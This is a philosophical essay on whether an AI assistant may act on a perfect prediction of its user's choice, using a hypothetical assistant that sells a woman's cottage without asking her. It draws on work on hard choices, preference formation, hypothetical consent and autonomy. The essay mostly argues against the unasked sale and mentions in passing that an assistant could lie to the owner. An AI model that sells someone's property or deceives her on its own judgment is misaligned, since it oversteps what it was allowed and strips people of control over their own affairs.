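1. In some choices, the person has no settled preference beforehand.
2. Choosing is what settles it.
3. A choice that somebody predicts but she never makes settles nothing.
4. So acting on the prediction doesn't give her what she wants, because there isn't yet anything she wants.

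The argument would apply even to a perfect predictor, because it doesn't depend on the prediction being wrong. Its conclusion covers only Ana's choice between selling the cottage and keeping it. She still wants other things, such as a decent pension and quiet summers, but these may not amount to a preference about the cottage.

The first premise can be false even when a person has never thought about an option. Ana has probably never considered swapping the cottage for a wheelbarrow, but she would rather keep the cottage, because things she already wants rule out the swap. The argument needs cases in which nothing about her favours either option yet.

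### Neither better nor equal

Ruth Chang (2017) describes such cases in *Hard Choices*. Someone tastes lemon sorbet and apple pie and judges that neither tastes better to her. If they were equally good, improving the pie with whipped cream would make it better than the sorbet, but she may find that it doesn't. Ana could reason the same way after thinking about the offer. If selling for £240,000 seems neither better nor worse than keeping the cottage, and an extra £1,000 doesn't make selling better than keeping it, the two options weren't equally good.

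Chang calls such options "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. They have roughly the same overall value but differ greatly in kind, as careers in law and philosophy might for someone suited to both. Two options can remain on a par after one is improved, which is impossible if they are equal. For example, plain pie and pie with cream can both be on a par with the sorbet, although pie with cream is better.

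A sceptic will say that Ana doesn't know which option is better. Chang replies that people's own judgement determines what tastes better to them, within a margin of error, so they aren't missing a hidden fact. For larger choices, she argues that people can be practically certain that neither option is better, just as they can be that they turned off the kitchen lights. Her argument is less convincing for the cottage, because Ana's future without it is partly a matter of fact, and a good forecast of the next ten years might show her that one option is better.

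Chang thinks that if the options are on a par, people can create a new reason by committing themselves to a feature of one of them. Someone who commits to the intellectual excitement of philosophy gains a reason to choose it that she didn't have before. Somebody else with the same options might commit to the financial security of law. Chang calls this a normative power, although it changes the chooser's own reasons and not what other people may do. In *Commitment, Reasons, and the Will*, Chang (2013) had already made a similar argument about love, that people's commitment to a partner is the source of their special reasons towards that partner and doesn't just trigger reasons they already had.

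Chang (2015) argues in *Transformative Choices* that people can't justify just anything by choosing it, because their other reasons limit what a commitment can do. She mentions the philosopher Jerry Cohen's example of a Mafioso who gives himself a reason to shoot an enemy in the kneecaps by deciding to do it. In her view, a commitment can tip the balance between options on a par, but the reasons against the shooting are much too strong for a commitment to outweigh.

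One can think that the chooser has something to settle without accepting Chang's theory of reasons. *An internalist approach to hard choices* (2024) argues that a choice is hard because a person's desires permit several rankings of the options, and that she resolves it by moderating the strength of those desires. If Ana's love of August evenings and her dislike of debt permit either ranking, she has to make one of those desires matter less.

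On Chang's account, Ana doesn't yet have most reason to sell at nine o'clock, even if the model correctly predicts that she would commit to selling by ten past. But Chang also says that people can "drift" into an option without committing to it, which she doesn't consider irrational. Ana might accept the offer only because it is the quickest way to get back to her dinner. The forecast "she would accept" is true in either case, and if she would only drift, even calling her would do little to settle whether she has most reason to sell. The second premise is therefore plausible for commitments but doubtful for choices in general.

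### Making a desire one's own

Harry Frankfurt reached a similar idea by thinking about people who already have conflicting desires. In a 1971 essay, he described a drug addict who wants the drug and also wants not to take it. The addict sides with the second desire, so if he takes the drug, he feels moved by a force other than his own will. Frankfurt called this siding "identification". In "Identification and Wholeheartedness" (1987), he argued that a person can identify with a desire by deciding in its favour without reservation, and that this decision makes the desire fully her own.

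Suppose the offer makes Ana long for the money and also dread the last day at the cottage. A model could detect both feelings and measure their strength. On the account in Frankfurt's 1987 essay, she would still have to decide which feeling to identify with, and it wouldn't have to be the stronger one.

Frankfurt later relied less on decisions. In "The Faintest Passion" (1992), he held that a person identifies with a desire if she is satisfied with it, that is, if she has no active interest in changing it. She can be satisfied without having chosen to be. If he is right, choosing is only one way to settle what a person wants, and a model could sometimes detect that Ana was already satisfied with a desire.

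### Answers that depend on the question

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic produced experimental evidence that some preferences don't exist until somebody asks about them. In a 1971 paper, they offered people pairs of bets with almost the same average payoff. For example, one bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and the other gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. People often chose the safer bet, but usually asked more for the riskier one when they named the lowest price at which they would sell each. In one experiment, nearly three-quarters of the 173 students asked more for the riskier bet in every pair where they had chosen the safer one. In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that careful controls and real payments would remove the pattern, but it persisted.

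Lichtenstein and Slovic concluded that people often construct a preference while answering, and that the form of the question affects what they construct. For example, people asked to price a bet focus on the amounts of money, while people asked to choose between bets give more weight to the chance of winning.

The assistant could similarly ask Ana "Will you take £240,000?" or "What is the least you would take?" She might say yes to the first question but answer £260,000 to the second. A perfect predictor would foresee both answers, but the first supports accepting the offer and the second supports rejecting it. Calling her doesn't avoid the problem, since the assistant still has to choose how to phrase the question. But if it asked both questions, Ana could notice the conflict and resolve it.

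### Dentists and pianists

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul discusses choices that change what the chooser values. Friedman's *Epistemically Transformative Experience* (2015) sets out the book's two main definitions. An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches a person something she couldn't have learned without it, such as what it is like to have a child. It is personally transformative if it substantially changes her core preferences or how she experiences being herself. Paul thinks people usually want to make major decisions by imagining what each life would be like, but that they can't do this properly when a choice would transform them.

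In Bloom and Paul's *Uncomfortable Decisions*, Paul says of choosing a career that "your choice determines what you want". Someone who becomes a dentist will come to care about what dentists care about and be glad she didn't become a pianist. If she becomes a pianist, she will be glad of that instead. The dentist might report being happier and the pianist might call her life more satisfying, but the chooser couldn't learn from either report which life would better build on what she cares about now.

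Chang's 2015 paper distinguishes between being transformed by a later event and being transformed by the choice itself, and this distinction weakens the support these cases give to the constitutive argument. An operation that partly restored Mike May's sight after 43 years of blindness is an example of a transforming event. For transformation by choice, Chang gives the example of a Hollywood plastic surgeon who gives up her comfortable life to volunteer in a war zone, and who may be a different person as soon as she makes that choice. Paul's dentist mostly changes through years of being a dentist, and those years might change her even if someone else had picked the career. If the assistant sold the cottage, Ana might also learn to love summers in the city, even though she didn't make the choice. Chang adds that an event can affect people differently when they have chosen it, so Ana might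 love those summers less than if she had chosen to sell.

Friedman doubts that people have to imagine a new life in order to choose it authentically. A woman who has badly wanted a child for years seems to act on her own desire when she decides to have one, even if she can't imagine parenthood in detail. Friedman also points out that people can rationally prefer not to be mauled by a shark without having experienced it. These are good reasons to doubt that Ana must imagine every summer without the cottage before she can have a preference about it.

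### An AI that picks a job

*Uncomfortable Decisions* begins with a joke about a behavioural economist agonising over a job offer. A friend reminds her that she studies decisions for a living and tells her to list the pros and cons, weight them and add them up. She yells back, "For God's sake, this is serious!"

Bloom and Paul then imagine that she hires a benevolent AI, which scores each job by how much people like her have enjoyed it and picks the one with the highest score. They assume that it would probably pick the job she would later say made her happier, but they still think something is missing. They distinguish autonomy, making the decision oneself, from a kind of authenticity, which requires understanding the possible lives by imagining them. She has neither if the AI chooses for her, and only autonomy if she asks just for its scores and then decides for herself.

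Bloom and Paul both think autonomy matters to people, but they disagree about authenticity. Bloom expects people to be comfortable with the AI's figures as long as the final choice remains theirs. Paul doubts they would be, because numbers leave out much of what matters about a life. She adds that an AI that maximised happiness might replace what the economist cares about now with something easier to satisfy. The economist would be glad afterwards, but that wouldn't show she had got what she wanted when she chose.

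Bloom agrees that happiness isn't everything, but he thinks an AI could also use data about meaning and purpose. Some evidence suggests that parents have less pleasant experiences than other people but more meaningful lives. He also argues that anyone who chooses has to compare the options on a common scale, even a suitor who insists that marrying his beloved was "no choice at all". People come to prefer what they have chosen even when they pick between two identical cookies, so the effect of choices on preferences doesn't show that people want to choose by imagining different lives. Paul accepts this last point.

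Bloom is persuasive about how people use advice. But his position doesn't support an AI accepting a job for someone who hasn't decided, because he assumes that the economist will make the final choice. The authors disagree about how Ana should think about the offer once the assistant has called her.

### Liking what one has chosen

Bloom's remark about cookies refers to research that began in 1956, when the psychologist Jack Brehm had women rate household products, choose between two of them, and rate them all again. In this "free-choice" design, people tend to rate the chosen item higher than before and the rejected item lower. Psychologists usually explained the change by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of having rejected something with attractive features. They thought people reduce this discomfort by changing how much they like the two items.

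Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), objected that the design would produce this result even if nobody's preferences changed. Suppose Ana's true liking for two posters is 6 and 8 out of 10, but her ratings are sometimes a point too high or too low. She first happens to rate both posters 7. If she then has to pick one, she will probably take the one she likes more. If her second ratings are right on average, they will be about 6 and 8. She will seem to like the poster she picked more than before and the other less, even though her choice only reflected a preference that her first ratings had missed.

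Alós-Ferrer and Shi showed that Chen and Risen's mathematical proof is incorrect as stated, though it can be repaired for a particular case (*Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, 2015). The practical problem remains, because Izuma and Murayama simulated people with perfectly stable preferences and still obtained the pattern that dissonance theory predicts (*Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, 2013). Chen and Risen also found this pattern in real people who made their choice only after rating everything twice, so the choice couldn't have affected either rating.

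That order of events gives researchers a control condition. If ratings change more when people choose after the first rating than when they choose after the second, the choice probably caused the extra change. Chen and Risen found no extra change in one experiment and a marginal one (*p* = 0.06) in another, where the choice mattered more to the participants. Izuma and Murayama describe another solution, in which the choice can't reveal any preference. Participants thought they were choosing between two holiday destinations flashed on a screen for 2 milliseconds, but they had been shown only meaningless letters. They later gave a higher rating to the destination they supposedly chose. When a computer made the choice, their ratings didn't change.

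Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) combined a much larger set of corrected studies, with 2,191 participants, in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*. The effect sizes below are in Cohen's *d*, which expresses a difference in standard deviations.

| Studies combined | Number | Effect size (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier meta-analysis, before the correction | 18 | 0.61 (0.55 to 0.66) |
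| Corrected studies, Izuma and Murayama | 4 | 0.26 (0.10 to 0.42) |
| Corrected studies, Enisman and colleagues | 43 | 0.40 (0.32 to 0.49) |

If changes in liking follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.40 means that a random person who has chosen will show a larger change than a random person in the control condition about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Enisman and colleagues found no sign that unpublished failures explain the result.

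Not every experiment finds an effect. In *Do Choices Affect Preferences?*, participants who had to compare the items directly showed no change. *Does choice change preferences?* (Alós-Ferrer and Granic, 2021) used bets with real payouts. Participants first chose between an original bet and an alternative. The researchers randomly made the alternative obviously better or worse, which let them control whether participants picked the original. Participants later had eight chances to choose the original bets over new ones. Those who had picked the originals earlier chose them 6.05 times on average, and those who had rejected them, 6.02 times. The researchers analysed 586 people, so they would probably have detected even a small effect. But they deliberately made the first choices easy, so participants didn't have to work out which bet they preferred.

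The dissonance explanation is also less secure than it was. In a related design, researchers have people argue against their own beliefs and test whether attitudes change more among those who feel free to refuse. The Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* describes a test of this design with nearly 4,900 participants in 39 laboratories. According to *A multilab replication of the induced-compliance paradigm of cognitive dissonance*, the results cast doubt on whether the design provides robust evidence for dissonance.

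Choosing therefore probably changes how much people like things, but only modestly. This gives some support to the constitutive view, but liking a poster slightly more is very different from forming a preference where there was none. Chen and Risen's objection also gives a reason to doubt the first premise, since people who rate two things equally may have preferred one all along. The effect doesn't seem to require anything as sophisticated as a commitment, since *When Not Choosing Leads to Not Liking* reports it in infants who couldn't yet talk.

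The holiday experiment is the most relevant to Ana, because participants' ratings changed only when they thought they had chosen for themselves. PsyPost's *Our preferences change to reflect the choices we make* describes a study in which this change was still present three years later, though Izuma and Murayama question whether its control condition was adequate after so long. If the result applies to cottages, a sale the assistant made alone wouldn't give Ana the same fondness for the outcome. But the participants hadn't really chosen. As in the choice-blindness experiments, believing they had was enough, so an assistant could perhaps produce the same fondness by lying to her.

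### Wants that need no choice

The model forecasts Ana's choice directly, so it doesn't need her to have a preference beforehand. But the forecast then supports only the claim that she would want to sell if someone asked her. The assistant can't justify the sale by claiming that she wants it now.

Preferring to sell seems different from being disposed to choose to sell, though someone might argue that they are the same. If they were, anyone whose choices were predictable would already have a preference about everything, which is hard to accept. Dry wood is disposed to burn when someone lights it, but it isn't burning yet. A preference for selling would also show in what Ana noticed and felt, and there is no sign of one before the call.

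It is less clear why the difference should matter to the assistant. People give friends novels they have never heard of, and nobody complains that the gift satisfied no existing want. Under the constitutive argument, the assistant can't justify selling Ana's cottage by saying that it is only giving her what she wants. It could still argue that the sale would be good for her, but that claim needs more support than a forecast of her answer. The comparison with gifts is also limited, because buying back a cottage is harder than leaving a novel unread.

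The model might also predict that she would come to be glad of a sale she never chose, and would regret it for years if the sale didn't happen. The constitutive view gives no reason to ignore that prediction. It implies only that selling the cottage tonight would serve a want she will have later. Whether someone else may sell it for that reason is a question about permission.

The argument's most serious limitation is that many wants are settled before anyone asks. If Ana had been longing for months to be rid of the upkeep, saying yes wouldn't have created her preference. Other wants follow from settled ones. If she has resolved to pay off her debts before anything else, and only a sale would do it, she may already want to sell, even if she hasn't realized that her plan requires it. For these wants, the first premise is false, and an accurate prediction can describe what she already wants.

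Comparing predictions of a person's answer under different conditions could help show whether her preference is already settled, which a single prediction can't show. If a model predicts that she would give the same answer however the assistant phrased the question and whatever mood she was in, she probably has a settled preference that explains her answer. If the prediction changes with the wording, she probably doesn't. This test is imperfect because someone might reliably form the same new preference each time she is asked.

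### Desserts, cottages and careers

Chang thinks options can be on a par even in small choices, such as those between hairstyles, desserts or toaster ovens. But it seldom matters that a trivial preference doesn't exist yet. If Ana has no preference between sorbet and pie, a friend who orders for her isn't overriding one, and she can form an opinion when the plate arrives. Bloom and Paul note that some people let a partner or even a waiter choose their meal. They also cite research in which people accepted a coin toss between the opera and the theatre but were uncomfortable with using one to decide whose life to save.

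The constitutive view is most convincing for commitments such as marriage, where the choice is part of what the person wants. In Chang's example, someone commits to building a life with George, who had been only a casual fling. A model might have predicted this for months, but the relationship remains a casual fling until she commits, and nobody else can do that for her. Careers are less clear, because a person can drift into one and grow to love it. A cottage differs from both, because someone else can sell it while Ana still has no preference about keeping it.

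## Consent given and consent predicted

Ana can want to sell the cottage without having given anyone permission to sell it. The assistant needs permission before it may sell, and normally Ana would give it by telling the assistant to go ahead.

### What a "yes" does

When Ana tells a stranger at the cottage door "Come in", he may enter, though before that he would have been trespassing. Her ability to change what he may do by saying so is a normative power. The philosopher Joseph Raz took the idea from law, where signing a will changes who will inherit a house, and suggested that people might have similar powers outside law. On his account, to promise is to communicate an intention to put oneself under an obligation by that very communication.

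People also change each other's duties without exercising a normative power. If Ana faints on her neighbour's path, he has to help her, but she didn't faint in order to give him that duty. Bennett explains in *A Review of David Owens, Shaping the Normative Landscape* (2015) that someone who exercises a normative power intentionally communicates that she is hereby changing what somebody must do.

David Owens's *Shaping the Normative Landscape*, the book Bennett reviews, also offers an explanation of why people have such powers. Owens thinks people care about what counts as wronging them as well as what happens to them. He explains consent by a "permissive interest", an interest in certain acts being wrongs unless we declare otherwise. Ana has an ordinary interest in nobody damaging the cottage. On Owens's view, she also has an interest in being able to decide whether a man in her kitchen is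 a guest or a trespasser.

This yields an argument against selling on a forecast:

1. A normative power changes what others may do only when the person who has it exercises it.
2. A prediction that she would exercise it is not an exercise of it.
3. So predicted consent can't change what others may do in the way that consent does.

Neither premise is about accuracy, so the argument applies even to a perfect predictor. Pruss (2022) shows the appeal of the first premise by asking why, if promising simply caused an obligation, someone couldn't cause the same obligation without promising. In standard cases, promising seems both necessary and sufficient for the obligation.

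Philosophers disagree about what counts as consenting. Some hold that consent is a state of mind, such as privately waiving a claim, and that speaking only informs others of it. Others hold that nobody has consented until she communicates it. On the first view, a model might discover that Ana has already consented, for example if she thought in the taxi "It can take anything over £230,000" but never sent the message. The model would then be detecting her existing consent rather than predicting that she would consent. If she has waived nothing, even in thought, she hasn't consented on either view.

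Murphy (2025), in *If You Do Have the Power to Promise*, argues against natural normative powers, the kind people would have without any social convention. This suggests a different challenge, because if conventions create these powers, a society could presumably adopt one that lets an agent sell a cottage based on a certified forecast of the owner's choice. States similarly let railway companies buy land from owners who refuse to sell. But the owner of the cottage would still not have agreed to sell it.

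### No contract at all

Ronald Dworkin made the best-known version of the argument. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls had defended principles of justice as those that people would agree to if they didn't know their own place in society. Dworkin replied in 1973 that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all, not even a weak one. He imagined a man who would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, before he learned on Tuesday that it was valuable. Nobody could fairly make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday just because he would have agreed to on Monday.

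The owner in this example has learned something since Monday, which might be why forcing the sale seems unfair. Ana, by contrast, would say yes tonight, on tonight's information. But even without the delay, there would be no contract. If the would-be buyer had taken the painting on Monday and left $100, he would have taken it without the owner's agreement. Enoch compares hypothetical consent, when used as a substitute for consent, to water that would have been there under other conditions, which doesn't help a thirsty person.

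Yet doctors do give transfusions to unconscious patients, and they say that the patient would have agreed. Enoch doesn't want to dismiss this reasoning as confused. Before he can defend it, he has to answer a second objection, that the patient's hypothetical consent adds nothing to the justification for the transfusion.

### Whether hypothetical consent does any work

The patient would have agreed for reasons, such as wanting to live or to see her children again. These reasons seem to justify the transfusion by themselves. Enoch sets out the objection in steps, which he calls the transitivity argument:

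1. The doctor may give the transfusion in virtue of the fact that the patient would consent.
2. She would consent in virtue of her underlying reasons.
3. If one thing holds in virtue of a second, and the second in virtue of a third, then the first holds in virtue of the third.
4. So the doctor may give the transfusion in virtue of her underlying reasons.
5. So her hypothetical consent does no work in justifying it.

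It is implausible to reject the second step by claiming that she would consent for no reason, because people choose the hypothetical conditions (being awake, being informed) so that she would respond to the relevant considerations. One could also object that "in virtue of" changes its meaning, since a bad reason for agreeing might explain her consent without justifying anything. Enoch thinks this objection works only in some cases, and accepts the argument as far as the fourth step.

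He denies that the fifth step follows. A substance may affect an organism because it dissolves in water, and it dissolves in water because of its physical structure. Its solubility can still explain the effect. If several different structures would make the substance soluble, and each would have the same effect on the organism, solubility is the better explanation because it is what they share. Similarly, the patient might have consented out of fear of death, love of life or blind trust in doctors, or because she wanted to finish a philosophy paper. If any of these reasons would be enough, what matters to the doctor is that she would have consented.

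The reply works well when the hypothetical condition is "if she were conscious". It works less well for "if he were rational", because asking what he would choose if he were rational is already close to asking what there is good reason to do.

"If someone rang her" is a condition of the better kind. If Ana said yes, the assistant could sell whether she was thinking of the roof, her debts or a boat she had seen. But Enoch stresses that he has only answered an objection. He still has to show that hypothetical consent can do some of what actual consent does, so he asks why actual consent matters. People want water because it quenches thirst, and hypothetical water can't do that. But if actual consent matters for several reasons, hypothetical consent might serve one and not another.

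### The needle and the creed

Enoch looks for these reasons by comparing five patients who need a transfusion to survive. Two are awake and refuse, one because her religion, Christian Science, forbids it and the other because he is terrified of needles. Two more are like them but unconscious, and each would refuse if awake. The fifth is also unconscious but would happily agree.

He thinks the doctor may treat the fifth patient and the unconscious patient who fears needles. He is unsure about the other three, but is confident that treating the Christian Scientist, awake or unconscious, is more troubling than treating the patient in the same state who fears needles.

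If he is right, the anxious patient is a problem for anyone who wants to act on predicted answers. A perfect model would predict that he would refuse, yet the doctor would still be permitted to treat him. Predicting what both patients would say if they were rational doesn't explain the contrast with the Christian Scientist, since we can stipulate that neither would refuse if rational. Predicting their later feelings doesn't explain it either. Under her religion, it might be forbidden to accept blood but not bad to have received it, so she might be perfectly content afterwards.

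Enoch's explanation is that one refusal runs deeper than the other. The anxious patient may see his fear as something he is stuck with and would like to lose. The Christian Scientist identifies with her commitment, in roughly Harry Frankfurt's sense, and wants it to guide what happens to her, so treating her against it is an assault on her self. Treating the anxious patient while he is awake would mean holding him down against his expressed wish, but that problem disappears once he is unconscious.

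Enoch calls the value at stake nonalienation, the part of autonomy that consists in having a life that fits one's own deep commitments. Hypothetical consent can serve this value if the conditions under which we imagine the person consenting bring out the desires she identifies with and filter out the rest. A doctor who withholds blood from the unconscious Christian Scientist respects her doctrine because it is hers, whether or not he sees any merit in it.

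A good enough model could also serve nonalienation. If Ana has long wanted a life with fewer possessions, and the cottage is the last thing tying her to her old life, then selling it fits her commitments whether or not anyone asks her.

### The last say over the salt

Enoch then imagines that he asks for the salt at dinner and his daughter, worried about his health, won't pass it. He appreciates her concern but insists that it is his body and his life. If she still refuses, she offends against his autonomy, though salt has nothing to do with his deep commitments. She denies him sovereignty, the part of autonomy that consists in having the last say over one's own matters.

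Hypothetical consent doesn't help when the concern is sovereignty. If a decision belongs to someone and he has made it, what he would have decided under other conditions is irrelevant. Enoch therefore concludes that hypothetical consent can sometimes replace actual consent when the concern is nonalienation, but never when it is sovereignty. He thinks this explains why people feel torn about hypothetical consent.

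Enoch has told his daughter what he wants, and she overrules him. Ana hasn't said anything, so an assistant that sells the cottage overrules nobody. A closer comparison would be a daughter who salts her father's soup while he is out of the room, knowing exactly how much he would have added. Most fathers wouldn't object. Enoch's political example is more useful because it involves higher stakes and no refusal. A dictatorship might govern in line with all its subjects' deepest commitments, but they would still have no say, and he thinks their autonomy would suffer. If he is right, sovereignty requires that a person make her own decisions, not just that nobody contradicts them.

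Enoch leaves open how the two values are related. Perhaps nonalienation is the fundamental one, and sovereignty matters only because people who have the last say usually end up with lives that fit their commitments. Perhaps each matters independently. Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, postpones the question again. There he describes having sovereignty over something as almost the same as having the power to consent to it. (They aren't quite the same, because a person who permits something hasn't yet settled whether it will happen.)

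With an ordinary, fallible model, this question would make little practical difference, because letting Ana decide would be the safer way to get a life that suits her. With a perfect predictor of her deep commitments, the question becomes decisive. The case for calling her is much weaker if sovereignty matters only as a means to nonalienation, since the predictor secures nonalienation without it, but the case keeps its full strength if sovereignty matters in itself. Enoch's later paper allows for an intermediate position, in which the power of consent might keep some of its significance even where the value behind it isn't at stake.

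### "You never asked"

Ana finds out that the assistant has sold the cottage. "I would have agreed," she says, "but you never asked." She concedes that the assistant predicted her answer correctly. If the only purpose of asking her was to find out that answer, she has nothing to complain about.

The absent colleague in Japa Pallikkathayil's example, who would gladly lend his book but would resent a borrower who didn't ask, could say the same. For such cases, Enoch suggests asking what an ideal adviser, looking after the colleague as he actually is, would want others to do, instead of asking what the colleague would do. Presumably this adviser would tell the borrower to ask. So we need to predict Ana's answers to two questions, "May I sell?" and "May I sell without asking you?" If she would say yes to the first and no to the second, even someone who relies on hypothetical consent has a reason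 to ring her.

Owens's theory gives Ana and the colleague a better defence against a sceptic who thinks they are just touchy. He argues that some acts are "bare wrongings", which wrong a person without going against any of her interests. The legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein described an example in which an intruder lets himself into your house while you are out, naps in your bed on his own clean sheets and leaves everything as it was. The intruder does no harm, but he wrongs you because the house is yours. In Owens's view, we can wrong each other in this way because it is good for us to control by declaration what counts as a wrong, even when a particular wrong does us no harm.

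The reviewer of Owens's book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* doubts that we need special interests to explain this. Social practices have to be simple enough for people to learn and to check that others follow them, so a rule such as "ask before you take" will apply in some situations where following it benefits nobody. Ana can also complain on this explanation, but her complaint rests on a rule that exists for the sake of other cases. Somebody who could always identify the exceptions might then ask why the rule should bind him. Owens's explanation leaves less room for that question because it treats her control as valuable in its own right. It remains open whether people have such non-instrumental reasons for wanting to choose.

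The assistant could also say in its defence that asking would have changed nothing. Estlund (2005), in *Political Authority and the Tyranny of Non-Consent*, reasons similarly about a different case. After a plane crash, a flight attendant who is helping the injured orders a passenger called Joe to do as she says. Estlund thinks it would be so wrong for Joe to refuse her authority that his refusal would have no effect, and he would have to obey as if he had agreed. A passenger in Joe's position who never gets the chance to agree has no complaint, since the duty would have been the same whatever the passenger answered.

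But Ana's answer would have mattered, because a yes would have permitted the sale and a no would have forbidden it. She was certain to say yes, but that doesn't make the two answers equivalent. She was also under no obligation to sell, so Estlund's argument gives no reason to treat her silence as agreement.

The forecast still matters morally. Enoch points out that consent can make an act less wrong without making it permissible, as a boxer's consent might if boxing were wrong anyway, and he thinks hypothetical consent could do the same. An assistant that sold the cottage knowing that Ana would hate the idea would have wronged her more seriously. In this case she may well forgive the assistant quickly, but forgiving it implies that it did wrong her.

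### Sex, marriage, burst pipes and a slow reply

Sex is the clearest case for the argument. If someone has refused, the fact that they would have agreed under other conditions doesn't make it permissible, however certain the prediction. Enoch concludes that what people care about most here is sovereignty. Estlund adds that a refusal stands even when it is wrong to refuse. He suggests that spouses may have some duty not to always refuse each other, but neither may touch the other without consent. Similarly, a car's owner may be mean not to lend it for a trip to the cinema, but nobody may take it without permission. But if a flatmate never lets anyone play the stereo, the others may after a while ignore him. Estlund doesn't claim to know exactly where the line falls, but notes that sex and the car involve a person's body or property. The cottage is property, so on this suggestion Ana's power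 over it resembles the car owner's.

Partners in a long relationship may do some things without asking, but this seems to rest on consent already given rather than consent predicted. Enoch allows that someone may wake a partner of many years with a touch that would require actual consent between other people, perhaps because the partner would have consented. Suppose a stranger with a perfect model of the sleeper correctly predicts that the sleeper would welcome the same touch from him. He plainly may not do it. Since the two predictions are equally good, the difference must come from the couple's history, in which they have told each other, in words and otherwise, what is welcome. *Consent, Interaction, and the Value of Shared Understanding* criticises philosophers who treat consent as merely making acts permissible, because the means by which people control their lives also affect what their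 relationships are like. For example, a husband who stopped asking his wife anything because he could predict her answers would change their marriage, even if his predictions were always right.

Most people think it is fine for a stranger to tap a sleeping train passenger on the shoulder at the last stop, because she would surely agree. The stranger is relying on a prediction, but the tap is trivial, and nobody could ask her without waking her first.

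In emergencies, too, asking is often impossible. The walker on the unstable bridge is awake and wants to go on, but nobody can explain the danger to him until an interpreter arrives. Holding him back protects his decision, since he can still choose to cross once he understands the danger. If a pipe burst at the cottage while Ana was on a plane, the assistant could call a plumber for a similar reason. Selling the cottage, however, would take a decision away from her, and a midnight deadline for a good price isn't the same kind of emergency when she has her phone with her.

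Finally, suppose Ana has already answered the phone and is reading the offer. The model predicts she will say yes within the minute, and the assistant accepts immediately. Her consent is no longer hypothetical, because she really is about to speak, but she hasn't given it yet. By the time she says yes, the assistant will already have accepted for her. The wrong seems tiny, like that of a friend who picks up your pen just before you nod, but the assistant has little excuse for it, because waiting would have taken only a minute.

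### "Act on your model of me"

The argument against predicted consent no longer applies if Ana has told the assistant in advance, "When I'm busy, act on your model of me." She has then exercised her power to consent, and the forecast is a condition of that consent rather than a replacement for it. The weather would be a condition in the same way if she had said, "Cover the garden furniture if it's going to rain." Enoch mentions a similar arrangement, in which someone who agrees to arbitration gives the arbitrator a power to create duties for her.

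This permission must ultimately rest on something Ana actually said. If the assistant infers from its model of her that she would have said "act on your model of me" if asked, it is still relying on predicted consent, now for the use of the model itself.

Ana's instruction also has limits. Ichikawa (2022), in *Abstract Methods, Duties of Care, and the Scope of Consent*, discusses a book by Tom Dougherty on which acts a given consent permits. If Ana gave her instruction while the assistant was booking restaurants, it probably doesn't extend to property. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* argues that consent is valid only if both sides share an understanding of how it has changed what they may do. Ana and the assistant don't share that understanding if she thought she was delegating dinner and it thought she was delegating everything she owns.

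Consent can be valid even when the person giving it is mistaken about something. Estlund thinks that a car owner may still consent to lending the car without knowing that the borrower will change the radio station, but arguably not without knowing that the borrower has no driving licence. By that standard, Ana's ignorance of how the software works might not matter, but it would matter if nobody had told her that the model had never predicted a choice bigger than buying a train ticket.

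She would also need to say which prediction she means, such as what she wants now or what she would choose after going through her accounts. If she hasn't said, the assistant should ask her about anything important on which those predictions differ.

A person may not be able to hand over authority over some things. Many philosophers who think consent can create authority deny that anyone can consent to become a slave, even if she sincerely wants to. Sex seems to be another such case. A person can tell a partner what is generally welcome, but an instruction to proceed whenever a model predicts she would say yes would remove her say at the time, which matters most in sex.

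If Ana rings at ten and says "Don't sell", her permission ends. If she had promised the buyer that she would sell, only he could release her, but she can withdraw the permission she gave the assistant herself. Her "no" exercises the same power as her earlier "yes". It can come too late to undo a completed sale, but it is valid even if the model rates it as out of character.

Predictions may still help the assistant understand Ana. Enoch discusses a composer whose score seems to contain a mistake, which others might correct out of respect for what she was trying to write. Similarly, if Ana types "accept £24,000" under an offer of £240,000, the assistant can reasonably suspect a missing zero. But if the composer is present and insists that the note is right, others can't claim to respect her sovereignty by changing it.

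Ana's permission technically still stands even if the assistant predicts that she would withdraw it if someone called, because a predicted withdrawal isn't a withdrawal, just as predicted consent isn't consent. But she told the assistant to act on its model of her, and if the model predicts that she would now cancel the sale, selling would hardly be following her instruction.

The case is more awkward if Ana anticipated her own "no" and added in January, "and if I ring up in tears, sell it anyway". Enoch's account doesn't settle whether she has the last say when she gives this instruction or when she phones. But if the assistant goes ahead, it is refusing her something that is hers while she asks for it, as the daughter does with the salt. Ana would do better to bind herself by a promise to her sister, who could hold her to it or release her from it.

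## What people value in being asked

Ana's power to permit or refuse a sale matters only if people have reasons to want such a power. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon thinks those reasons explain why consent has moral force at all. In *Responsibility and the Value of Choice* (2013), he starts from people's reasons for wanting what happens to depend on how they respond when offered a choice, and he rejects the view that people simply have a basic power to make things permissible by agreeing to them. If he is right, whether the assistant must call Ana depends on which of those reasons still apply when the prediction is perfect.

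### Dinner, presents and clothes

Scanlon (1988), in *The Significance of Choice*, describes three such reasons. The first is instrumental. He orders his own food in a restaurant because he will then probably like what he gets. This reason depends on his judgement, which may be poor if he is drunk or wants to show off his French. If he doesn't know the cuisine, a friend who does might order better for him.

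He calls the second reason demonstrative. He wants to choose his wife's anniversary present himself, although she would be more likely to get something she likes if she chose it. His choice can show what he feels about her, how well he remembers her tastes and how much time he was willing to spend. He also wants to write his own lectures, even if a talented graduate student might write better ones.

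The third reason is symbolic. When people normally make a choice for themselves unless they are incompetent, making it for someone suggests that she is. Teenagers may feel humiliated if their mothers insist on choosing their clothes. According to *The concise argument*, an editorial in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, Tom Walker has argued that choice has this symbolic value in healthcare too.

A perfect predictor of Ana's choices would satisfy the instrumental reason for asking her, since she would get whatever she would have picked. Predicting what will please her might even lead to better results than letting her choose.

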